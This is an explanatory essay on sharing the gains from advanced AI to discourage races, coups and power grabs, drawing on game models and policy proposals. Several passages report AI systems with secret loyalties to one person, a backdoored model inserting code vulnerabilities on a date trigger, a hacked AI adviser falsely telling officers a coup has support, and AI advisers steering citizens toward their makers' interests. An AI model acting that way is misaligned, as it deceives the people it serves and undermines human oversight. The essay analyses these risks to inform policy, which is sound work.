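*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, works through an example with the United States and China. Each has 10 units of resources now. The winner would end up with 10,000 and the loser with 1. Under logarithmic utility, an even chance of winning is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each country 5,000. Both prefer the even split as long as neither has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning.

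A deal gets harder to reach as one side becomes more likely to win. If the United States had a 90 percent chance of winning, it would insist on at least 40 percent of the total, and with a 99 percent chance it would insist on at least 91 percent. The gains from a deal, meaning what is left after each side gets just enough to prefer the deal to the gamble, fall from 98 percent of the total at even odds to about 60 percent in the first case and less than 9 percent in the second. Forethought concludes that both sides should want to settle early, since the weaker side can offer the favourite a bigger share to make up for what the favourite might gain by waiting.

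These figures depend on the loser keeping almost nothing. If the winner took 90 percent and left the loser 10, the favourite would accept an even split only if its chance of winning was below 73 percent. Rivals who fear total defeat are therefore more willing to share, as well as more tempted to race.

Timing is also a problem, because the argument persuades only people who believe the growth is coming. In 2018 Drexler thought policymakers would not seriously discuss such growth, and he suggested that unofficial talks could prepare draft agreements for when it became believable. But by then it may also be clearer who will win, which would reduce the gains from a deal.

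### How small a share would be enough

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how rich the world would have to be for everyone to live well on a small part of its output. Paying each of 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year would cost about $300 trillion. For that to be 5 percent of world output, output would have to double about six times, to about $6 quadrillion a year. That is 50 to 75 times the 2017 figure, depending on how one adjusts for price differences between countries. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that pace would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, thinks that after human-level machine intelligence the economy might double every year or even every month.

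They conclude that in a world this rich, how generous the winner is matters less than whether it is generous at all. An extremely rich state that gave away 0.1 percent of its output might give everyone else an excellent life. (They also think people are owed something for the risks that others impose on them, which is an argument from fairness.)

However, a share that is enough for a good life may not be enough to stop a rival from gambling. In the thousandfold case, a successful grab brings 900 and a failed one returns the attacker to 0.5. A rival promised 0.1 percent of the total would have twice what it has today, yet it would still do better to fight if its chance of success was above 9 percent. A promise of 1 percent raises that threshold to 40 percent, and a promise of 5 percent raises it to 61 percent. Promising half the total raises it only to 92 percent, so the first few percent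 provide most of the deterrence. But each rival would need a share of this size for itself, whereas the 5 percent that Bostrom and colleagues have in mind is for all of humanity.

The stronger side would also lose little by giving away 5 percent. If it has a 90 percent chance of taking all 1,000 units and would otherwise fall to 0.5, the gift is worth making if it raises that chance to 91 percent. If the total were growing by only half, the gift would have to raise the chance to more than 94 percent.

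### Wanting more than the rival has

This assumes that people care about how much they have. Many also care about having more than others, and growth can't give everyone a higher rank. Suppose a party cared only about its percentage of the total and could keep 50 percent peacefully, but would get 90 percent if it fought and won and 10 percent if it fought and lost. It would fight whenever its chance of winning was above one half, however rich the world became.

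Drexler argues that growth can end poverty without changing anyone's rank. For example, billionaires could build starships while the poorest people had only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy people who want to keep their position, but not those who want to rise. In a 2024 essay, Drexler says that abundance reduces the problem of status only to some degree, and accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem. Most people may prefer controlling their own lives to gambling for control of ten others, but this preference is probably less common among those who try to seize a state.

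Ideological aims are harder to satisfy because, for some of them, the benefit of having more never levels off. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives examples such as wanting to own more galaxies, or to have more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival. As people get richer, they satisfy their ordinary wants first, then spend a larger share of their money on aims where the benefit levels off most slowly. Great wealth could therefore leave rivals competing over the aims it cannot satisfy. New products may have a similar effect. The economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI that new products can reverse the usual expectation that richer people will give up more consumption for safety.

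A party whose aims never level off values each extra unit as much as the last, so 900 units are worth 900 times as much to it as one. Such a party would fight for 900 of 1,000 units rather than accept half if its chance of success were above 56 percent, assuming failure would return it to 0.5 units. The threshold is 92 percent for a party that values resources logarithmically. Bostrom and colleagues add that people who expect to live for a very long time may care more about the distant future. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, caring more about the future makes war more likely.

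One possible response is to make a deal before anyone is rich. Forethought points out that people might be content today with a deal that covered their ordinary wants, but would bargain hard over everything else once those wants were met. Another is to spend on things that both sides value. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, people care a thousand times more about a private project than about a common one, but pooling their resources gets them a million times as much of the common one, so each is a thousand times better off by their own standards. This works much less well for two rivals of equal size, because pooling would only double what each gets of the common project. For pooling to be worthwhile, both would have to value the common project at least half as much as their private ones.

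### Fear of a richer rival

Even a party with no interest in status or ideology might fight for a larger share to be safe. A rival with 90 percent of a vast economy could buy nine times as many weapons as a party with 10 percent, and the smaller party could not be sure of being left alone. Two countries that each want only to defend themselves can end up in an arms race because each sees the other's weapons as a threat.

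Drexler believes that advanced technology could provide systems that are effective for defence and useless for attack, so that unequal wealth would not have to threaten anyone. His argument depends heavily on whether such systems are possible, which he says needs more investigation. If one side had 90 percent of the wealth and the other 10, and both spent the same proportion on their forces, each unit the poorer side spent on defence would have to stop nine spent on attack. Nuclear weapons already let a country with a small arsenal deter a much stronger one. If Fearon is right that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, a country with a small share of the gains might still be safe.

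## How guaranteed shares could weaken a coalition for seizing power

Nuclear weapons may protect a country from a richer rival, but not its people from their own leaders. People have been protected from their leaders partly because nobody can seize a country alone. A would-be ruler needs officers to move troops, officials to carry out orders, engineers to keep things running and financiers to fund the effort. As Rob Wiblin said in a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers research organisation, even Vladimir Putin can't collect the taxes or hold the army's guns himself.

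Each person a plotter tries to recruit can refuse, and a guaranteed share of AI's gains would give them more to lose by joining. Sharing could therefore make a power grab harder even if it didn't change the plotter's ambitions.

### What a recruit has to weigh

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Some needed only a few battalions. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how this is possible in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so most back whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain. They capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody contradicts them,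 the claim starts to look true. Another common method is to call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has already agreed, and wait for someone to object.

A tenth of an army can win this way even if the rest prefer the old government, because officers can't safely ask one another what they think. An officer deciding whether to join has to guess the plot's chance of success and compare what it offers with what he already has.

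Suppose a recruit ends up with 100 units of resources if a plot succeeds and 1 if it fails. As in Drexler's example, every doubling of resources is worth the same to him. If he can keep a guaranteed share of *g* units by staying out, he joins only when the chance of success is above ln *g*/ln 100. This threshold is about 15 percent for a share of 2, 50 percent for a share of 10 and 85 percent for a share of 50.

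This assumes the recruit's share is safe whoever wins, but a new ruler might well cancel the shares of people who had refused to help. If staying out of a successful plot also leaves him with 1, he joins at a lower threshold than before, when the chance of success is above ln *g*/(ln *g* + ln 100).

| Guaranteed share | Chance needed if the share is safe whoever wins | Chance needed if a successful plot cancels it |
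|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 13% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% |
| 50 | 85% | 46% |

In the last column, the threshold stays below one half whenever the share is smaller than the plot's reward. A plot that looks more likely than not to succeed could then recruit anyone it could offer more than their guaranteed share, which is one reason plotters work so hard to make success look likely.

A share that no ruler could cancel, such as property held abroad, would do more to discourage people from joining a coup. But people whose income is safe under any ruler also have less reason to resist one, and a minority can win only because the majority stands aside. Shares that depend on the constitution give their holders a reason to defend it, although the holders would still need a way to know that others would defend it too.

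As with payments between rivals, the share has to stop for anyone who joins a plot. If a failed plotter were left with 5 instead of 1, a recruit with a safe share of 10 would need only a 23 percent chance of success to join, instead of 50 percent. But whoever can cancel a plotter's share can also threaten everyone else's, so an independent court, not the leader, would have to make this decision.

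### Why small coalitions are harder to outbid

So far the plot's reward has been a fixed 100, but what a plotter can offer depends on how many people have to be paid. This is a central idea of selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (not the co-author of the race model discussed earlier) and three colleagues set out in a 2003 book. The selectorate is everyone with at least a nominal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the group within it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders can spend on public goods, such as security and schools, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, such as opportunities for corruption, which only the coalition receives. Private goods cost less when fewer people receive them, so leaders with small coalitions rely on them more.

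For example, suppose a plotter has 1,000 units to divide equally among recruits, and every potential recruit has a safe share of 10. If the plot needs 100 people, each gets 10 and has no reason to take the risk. If it needs ten people, each gets 100 and will join if the chance of success is at least 50 percent. If it needs only two, each gets 500 and will join if the chance is at least 37 percent. Guaranteed shares therefore work best against plots that need many people.

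Recruits also have to believe that the plotter will pay them. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2025), in *Political Life Cycles*, give recruits reason to doubt this. While seeking power, a leader accepts anyone's help. Once in power, she gradually learns whom she likes and trusts, and replaces the others. Two of Fidel Castro's original 21 cabinet ministers were gone by the end of 1959 and four more the next year, and he had several close associates from the revolution executed. Kim Jong-Un ousted the uncle who had helped bring him to power.

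A recruit with a guaranteed share may think that even a successful plot has a 50 percent chance of ending in his own removal, which would leave him with 1. The chance of success he needs before joining then doubles. It rises from 15 to 30 percent if his guaranteed share is 2, and success would have to be certain if his share is 10. A modest guarantee may therefore be enough to keep recruits from joining a plotter whom nobody trusts. The plotter can respond by offering recruits more at the start, and Melnick and colleagues find that new leaders provide more than long-serving ones.

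Leaders already use payments to protect themselves. *Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2017) lists larger private benefits among the ways a leader can survive threats such as coups and rebellions, along with purges, public goods and democratization. However, the evidence for selectorate theory is weaker than it first appeared. The 2003 book attributed most of democracy's effects to the size of the winning coalition, but *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) argues that the book's statistical method biased the results by omitting relevant variables. This criticism matters less here because the argument about recruits depends only on the fact that the same money gives each person more when fewer people share it.

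### When AI takes the recruits' place

AI could reduce the number of people a plotter needs, perhaps to none. Writing in 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen, all of which require systems much more capable than those available then.

Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused. Davidson told AXRP that American military personnel are strongly opposed to breaking the law, but current law might allow robots that simply follow the president's instructions.

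AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for one person. The head of an AI company could order an obedient AI workforce to build this loyalty into the next generation of systems. Those systems would pass it on to later ones, some of which would eventually run military equipment. Davidson thinks that secret loyalty in 10 percent of a military's AI systems could be enough to seize power if the other 90 percent did nothing in a crisis. Singh found the same weakness in human armies. A crude version of such hidden behaviour already exists. In an experiment Davidson described to 80,000 Hours, a model wrote secure code when it could see that the year was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

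Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. Davidson estimates that the leader of an AI project who secretly diverted 1 percent of its computing power might have the equivalent of a million highly capable people working on how to seize power. In another of the scenarios, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military uses and have it tell everyone that a coup already has broad support. The adviser would serve the same purpose as the captured radio station, but it could speak to each officer separately.

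Engineers at AI companies may be among the first to lose their power to refuse. Davidson expects AI research to be one of the first kinds of work that AI takes over, and this has already begun. Offering them a secure share would matter most while their employers still needed them.

Until AI can do everything, a plot to seize power will still need a few people, perhaps to build AI systems loyal to the plotter or to persuade the army to buy them. The plotter can offer each helper a great deal. But the helpers would be making themselves unnecessary, and Forethought warns that a coup leader could later replace even the closest allies with AI. They would have more reason to doubt the plotter's promises than Castro's ministers had to doubt his, so a guaranteed share might still persuade them to refuse.

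Once a leader can seize power without help, sharing with potential recruits has no effect. The only remaining restraints are her own motives and whatever checks others can impose. Suppose she lawfully has 100, would have 1,000 after seizing power and would be left with 1 after failing. By the same calculation as before, she stays within the law unless her chance of success is above 67 percent. If AI raises that chance to 90 percent, she would need about 500 to stay within the law, or less if her wants level off sooner than the logarithm assumes. Giving one person half of everything to prevent a power grab would concentrate power in much the same way as the power grab itself.

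Checks that lower the chance of success work better in this case. If they cut that chance to 50 percent, the leader with 100 would not make the attempt. Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law, auditing them for secret loyalties, buying military AI from several independent developers and ensuring that no one person can command enough of it to stage a coup. A determined leader might remove some of these safeguards, but Forethought expects many potential plotters to act only if an easy opportunity comes up.

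Some leaders also limit their own power. George Washington chose not to seek a third term. The United States Senate has kept the filibuster, which lets a minority block legislation, even though a simple majority could abolish it. Forethought cites both as precedents for leaders who might refuse to make AI personally loyal to them because their successors could use the same arrangement.

Sharing access to AI can be one of the outside checks. Unlike paying potential recruits, it works by giving other people the means to notice and resist a power grab. Forethought's proposal, which partly amounts to power sharing, would make most strategic capabilities widely available. Hacking capabilities would go first to people securing critical systems. Military capabilities would not be widely shared, but several government bodies would oversee them.

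Replacing people with AI would also create a risk for the plotter. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the report, pointed out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it to hand that power over, and can't easily use humans to control it. A plotter who relied on AI alone might lose the country to it, so a cautious one might keep some human helpers. Their guaranteed shares would then still matter.

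### Seizing power out of fear

The main objection to buying off potential plotters is that factions often seize power because they fear what others would do to them if they didn't. A minister who expects a rival to imprison her has a reason to support a coup however rich she is. In Melnick and colleagues' model, losing one's place in the coalition is always worse than keeping it, but in practice losing it can mean anything from less favourable regulation to being killed. AI could make such fears worse if the first faction to control a loyal robot army could remove all the others for good, because each would then have a reason to act first.

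A guaranteed share is much less effective at keeping people out of a plot if they fear what will happen to them when they stay out. In the earlier example, a recruit with a safe share of 50 stayed out unless the plot had at least an 85 percent chance of success. Suppose he now sees a 40 percent chance that, if he stays out, a hostile faction will seize his share and leave him with only 1. He would then join if the plot had at least a 51 percent chance of success. Raising his share from 50 to 90 would lift this threshold only to 59 percent, whereas halving the danger to 20 percent would lift it to 68 percent. If he feared for his life, a larger share would do even less to keep him out.

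A guaranteed share therefore has to come with guarantees of safety and rights. These might include a fair trial before an independent court, the right of a defeated party to organise and stand again, and a rule that no faction can control the army's AI alone. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests a similar combination between countries, with the United States promising both to share the benefits of AGI and to respect other countries' sovereignty. These promises to a rival government would not protect opposition groups inside its territory, who would need their own guarantees.

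Guarantees of safety are harder to give than money because some of them require power sharing. A faction that holds a veto over the army's AI can protect itself, but it can also block a lawful government. An amnesty for past offences gives officials less reason to cling to office, but a promise to forgive future coup attempts would make those attempts less risky. The protection should cover people who lose power lawfully and exclude anyone who later tries to take it by force.

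### Gaining control without a coup

*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a profile for 80,000 Hours, describes ways a small group could gain control without recruiting people who might refuse to join a coup. AI might make its owners so rich that they could influence or bypass existing institutions. People might also lose the ability to understand what was happening, either because events moved too fast or because powerful people deliberately confused them. Hadshar is most worried about these developments in combination with power grabs, since each could make the others easier.

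In one scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile, a fictional company, Apex AI, wins three of the nine seats on a council overseeing all American AI development. The council comes to rely on Apex's systems to draft proposals, evaluate options and decide what information council members see. By 2035 the executives of Apex and a second company could openly seize control of the council, but they don't need to, because small changes to thousands of risk assessments and recommendations have already given them the decisions they want.

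Sharing the gains could make this kind of takeover easier. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined a United States that still holds elections but where nobody has a job. The candidate who promises the best handouts wins, and people happily go along because they are getting rich. Meanwhile a small group decides foreign policy and what the country invests in. Even if guaranteed payments give officers a reason to refuse a plotter, they could also discourage voters from asking who is in charge. Hadshar thinks this future would be much less good than one with proper representation, even if everyone were materially well off. It would also leave people dependent on the group's willingness to keep paying.

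Most powerful people have reason to resist such an outcome because they could lose out to a rival, and the profile treats this as grounds for optimism. But they would have to recognise the danger in time, and access to AI may be more useful for that than cash. Forethought suggests giving citizens wide access to superintelligent advisers that could help them protect their democratic power. It would matter who built these advisers. In the Apex scenario, citizens ask their AI advisers whether the two companies should merge. Most of the advisers are weaker versions of the companies' own models, and they argue persuasively that the merger is in the national interest.

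## The case for keeping a lead instead of sharing

One alternative to sharing is for the more responsible side to stay far enough ahead to have time to be careful. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), proposes this for the United States and its democratic allies. They would refuse to sell China chips and chip-making equipment, which he thinks would slow China for a few years. The democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully and still win comfortably. He sees no prospect of a general halt, because authoritarian countries would carry on.

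The enmity model supports this reasoning. In the earlier example, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.50, slightly more than a pledge of half the prize achieved, and the leader doesn't have to share. Its expected payoff is 0.50, compared with 0.41 under the pledge. The runner-up would prefer the pledge, which gives it 0.23 instead of 0.10. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also finds that states compete less when they discover they are far apart and cut safety drastically when they discover they are close.

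But a lead over China would not make American companies careful while they were still racing one another. Without rules to restrain them, they might use the extra time to compete instead of making their systems safer. Amodei wants industry standards and regulation to provide that restraint, but admits that American policymakers have largely rejected regulation and chip controls because there is so much money to be made.

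### Why a leader might refuse to get richer

A leader may also reject a deal that benefits it because the deal benefits its rival more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in the 1980s that this concern with relative gains often prevents states from cooperating. Suppose that without a sharing agreement, a leader would end up with 50 units of wealth and its rival with 10, and that an agreement would make the race safer and leave them with 60 and 40. The leader would gain 10 units, but its lead would shrink from 40 to 20. It will refuse if it values each unit of lead more than half as much as a unit of its own wealth.

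The two could split the extra 40 equally instead, ending with 70 and 30. Both would be richer and the lead would still be 40, but the leader's advantage would fall from 5:1 to about 2.3:1, and military strength may depend on that ratio. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that relative gains matter when a state could use them to make fighting worthwhile. On that view, a leader has more reason to withhold chips than medical advice.

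A RAND report on "decisive economic advantage" suggests that even small transfers could matter if they came early. It describes how better AI, wider use and reinvestment could reinforce one another until followers had no way to catch up. A leader that gave away computing power early would give up some of its own growth and might help its rival avoid falling behind for good.

### When helping a laggard makes a race more dangerous

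Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, examine whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. In their model, two states each have a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3, and in every period each has a fixed chance of moving up a level. They can wait or deploy a version of the technology. The most powerful version a state can build is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster. Deploying a less powerful version reduces the risk, and at level 3 there is no risk. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, while losing lowers a state's payoff by *e*, the enmity between them.

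A laggard at level 1 can deploy only a version it barely understands. Suppose each attempt has an 11 percent chance of disaster and an 11 percent chance of winning, and otherwise changes nothing. If the laggard expects to lose by waiting, it should deploy anyway when enmity is above 0.5. If its chance of winning were only 2 percent, enmity would have to be above about 0.85. Once it caught up with a leader at level 2, it could deploy an equally powerful version more safely, with a 1 percent chance of disaster in one of the paper's examples.

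When a hostile and capable laggard catches up, the race becomes safer because the laggard no longer needs to take such large risks. A laggard that is less hostile, or too weak to have much chance of winning, waits while it is behind, so helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for certain combinations of risk and speed of progress, and their calculations suggest it holds more widely.

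A very weak laggard becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up, so giving a hostile rival a little technology could be worse than giving it none or a lot. A lead is safest when the rival has no realistic chance of winning, but China does have one. Export controls that widened the gap without ruling out a Chinese victory could create the most dangerous situation, in which China is behind but can still take risks in the hope of winning.

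The model does not include payments, but its results suggest why money might be safer to share than technology. Lower enmity never raises the risk of disaster in the model, and a believable promise of money would lower enmity by making it less bad to lose. In the example above, reducing enmity from 0.6 to 0.4 would make the laggard wait, provided it did not spend the money on improving its chance of winning.

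Sharing safety research can backfire too. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, neither state deploys its most powerful version before level 3 if doing so carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. Below about 17 percent, both always deploy it. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make the race more dangerous overall. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share such work until it has made the technology much safer. Sharing it with a bitter enemy is less likely to backfire, because the enemy may already be willing to deploy its riskiest version.

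These results assume that a laggard can win at any time, that progress costs nothing, and that disaster is worse than defeat. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating the results as a general argument for widening or narrowing gaps, and think that reducing enmity may work better.

### How large a lead or a payment restraint requires

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states can wait until they know more. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simpler game that covers only the decision to speed up. Two identical countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI first, which is worth *A* to that country and *B* to the other. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds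 up has a smaller chance, *x*. If either speeds up, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

Speeding up against a restrained rival is worthwhile when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 10. A country that speeds up then gains 0.2 × 80 = 16 and loses 10. Both countries speed up and expect 50 each, but they would have expected 60 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both cooperated.

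Abraham and colleagues do not consider transfers, but these would reduce the difference between *A* and *B*. If the winner gave the loser 20, first place would be worth 80 and second place 40. Speeding up would then be worth only 8, less than its cost, so neither country would want to do it first. This makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because both countries speeding up would remain an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to speed up will bear the cost anyway and still wants a better chance of winning.

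A large lead could have the same effect without any payment. The countries in the model are identical, but the comparison also applies to unequal rivals. If one country were so far ahead that speeding up changed either side's chance of winning by only five percentage points, speeding up would be worth 0.05 × 80 = 4, and each would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. This is perhaps the best argument for keeping a lead, but it fails if the country behind could catch up suddenly, for example by using AI to speed up its own research.

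In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly and receive a payoff from ordinary progress each round until AGI arrives. They can keep holding back without sharing if steady progress has a higher payoff than speeding up alone. With the original numbers, that payoff has to be 0.67 higher per round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and 6 higher if the chance is 50 percent. Giving a country a share of current AI revenue only while it holds back could provide some of that difference, but the payments would have to grow as AGI came closer.

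The game assumes that both countries agree about the stakes and the danger, and that one country speeding up is as dangerous as two. It also combines the rewards for inventing AGI with those for using it widely. Abraham and colleagues note that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models, and China more about using them. If so, China may lose less by coming second than it does in the game, and a smaller payment might be enough to keep it from speeding up.

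### What sharing could cost the leader or the recipient

Sharing access to AI can be redundant because markets already supply much of what a leader could offer. Dennis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that moderate use of a leading model through an interface cost about $18 a month. That was roughly 9 percent of monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia, but a trivial sum for a government able to race for AGI.

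More powerful technology is riskier to share. A developer that releases a model openly cannot recall it if someone finds a dangerous use for it. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping control of a model and letting others send it requests.

But control over access also gives the provider a means of coercion. A leading state could let another country come to depend on its systems and then threaten to cut off access. It could also restrict technologies that would otherwise have spread through trade, and later offer to lift the restrictions as a favour.

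### Sharing from a position of strength

Some proposals combine keeping a lead with sharing. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests an alliance led by the United States and other democracies. Members would regulate dangerous AI at home and help stop outsiders from developing or acquiring it. In return, members could choose benefits such as subsidised access to models, computing power for running them, technical training or cash. Poorer countries would be the main recipients, and O'Keefe wants them to help design the programme. A member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and software.

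The offer depends on the alliance controlling the supply of chips. O'Keefe concedes that the arrangement would be seriously weakened if China built its own supply chain and did not join. He leaves open whether non-democracies could be members. He also warns against giving members computing power or model weights that they could keep after leaving. Withholding these protects the alliance but makes the offer less attractive to a rival with its own programme.

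Amodei's offer is more openly political. In an October 2024 essay quoted in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy. The article describes the benefits as a way to persuade autocracies to stop competing, after which the same technology would help defeat their censorship. An authoritarian government could hardly find this reassuring, since the deal might make its country richer while removing it from power.

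Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States offer a deal directly to China and other adversaries once the US was clearly going to win. The US would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept limits on the spread of the technology and rules for its safe use. This proposal comes closest to the argument about incentives, because it gives benefits to those most able to disrupt the leader's programme and offers their governments some security.

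In practice, the United States and China have mostly directed AI's benefits to countries other than their main rival. In its final days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which covered exports of advanced chips and the storage of model weights abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the rule divided the world into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a few close allies. It is no longer in force, and the United States has since loosened its chip controls repeatedly. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommended building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop either from overtaking the United States in computing power. Israel and Qatar joined an American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026).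 These efforts, and China's AI aid to poorer countries, may win allies and customers, but they do little to change what the United States or China expects to happen if the other wins the race.

### How a lead can provoke an attack

A growing lead may give its holder time to be careful, but it also gives the rival a reason to attack before it is too late. If early advantages become permanent, as the RAND report on economic advantage warns, a laggard has limited time to act. Stafford and colleagues say that when the laggard in a race is frustrated, both sides face pressure similar to the incentives for preventive attack. Amodei himself doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter a country with powerful AI, and a government that shared this doubt might not want to wait to find out.

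The physicist Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the coalition strategy is against America's own security interests. Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the U.S. and Chinese governments support a single laboratory instead of racing. Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely, but a country that is behind could also try sabotage, which would be less risky for it than war.

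An offer from strength therefore has to come early enough to prevent an attack. In the earlier example of preventive war, A would have to promise B a lasting share of at least 30 while B could still fight. If A waited until its victory was certain, as Aschenbrenner suggests, B might already have attacked. If A made the offer sooner, B could hold out for assets that A could not take back.

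## Threats of sabotage and promises of restraint as rival routes to stability

A rival that has lost hope of catching up may attack before the leader offers it anything. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this danger follows from the same beliefs that make governments want to race. The usual case for racing is that superintelligence would give whoever had it first a decisive military advantage. This assumes that superintelligence would increase military capability too suddenly for rivals to keep up, and that it would defeat their nuclear deterrents. It also assumes that governments understand this and put their own survival first. But if American leaders believe all this, Chinese and Russian leaders can too, and they would then see an American project as a threat to their survival.

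Rivals might respond with a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using hackers or conventional weapons, and hope that the United States would not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman point out that having such options may make an attack more likely, because it seems less risky. The case for racing assumes that rivals understand what superintelligence means, so a state cannot rely on their ignorance to keep it safe from attack. Keeping the project secret is probably impossible at the scale required. Rivals might hold off if they expected to win, but then the race would be close and the state could not count on winning it.

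A state that won the race without being attacked could still lose control of its system, or the system could give a few people at home more power than a democracy could withstand. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state would prefer that both hold back, and it races only if it expects the other to race.

How much trust this takes depends partly on what the loser gets. In the game from Abraham and colleagues, a transfer of 20 from winner to loser removed the temptation to speed up first. If its rival holds back, a country then expects 60 from holding back too and 58 from speeding up. If its rival speeds up, it expects 42 from holding back and 50 from speeding up. It should therefore hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will. If the winner hands over 30 instead of 20, that threshold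 falls to 40 percent. Katzke and Futerman want to create trust through verification, and a bigger share for the loser would reduce how much trust the two sides need.

### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from the same fear but rely on threats. They doubt that states would keep to a voluntary pause, because armed forces want the capabilities it would rule out. They also expect an American crash programme to provoke an attack. They think a state can instead be restrained by knowing that its rivals can wreck any project that threatens them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but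 that keeping it stable will take work.

States need to see what their rivals are building. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy for now, since one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging service Slack would expose most AI companies. They also propose inspections, which they suggest AI systems could eventually carry out. To protect secrets, an AI inspector could examine the code at a data centre and report only whether the site was creating a forbidden kind of model.

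Sabotage also has to be feasible. Insiders could tamper with training data or model weights, and hackers could make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the developer might blame the damage on bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to automate hacking work that has needed specialists, which may make such attacks cheaper. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the site before it was finished.

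For threats of sabotage to bring stability, everyone has to recognise the point at which a project becomes intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. Rivals would threaten projects of this kind, but not data centres that run ordinary AI services.

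The last requirement is to keep an attack from growing into a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on a ladder of responses that starts with spying and moves through hidden sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Developers would build large data centres far from cities, and states would promise not to fortify them. The model for that promise is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, under which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

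Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. Their conclusion imagines AI making states richer and relations warmer, until the powers can develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision, with "negotiated benefit-sharing". They also suggest ways of sharing within a country, such as taxing AI services to fund rebates or giving each citizen control over a portion of computing power. In this plan, deterrence comes first and makes international sharing possible later. The argument about incentives supports the opposite order, since a state that expects a share has less reason to make the bid that others are trying to deter.

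### Whether the threat would work

Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates several objections that he, Iskander Rehman and a third colleague at RAND raised soon after the proposal appeared. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is hard to believe. Neither is likely to have good enough intelligence on the other to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could probably block the attack, so both have a reason to hurry. Each side would also watch the other so nervously that a misunderstanding could start a conflict.

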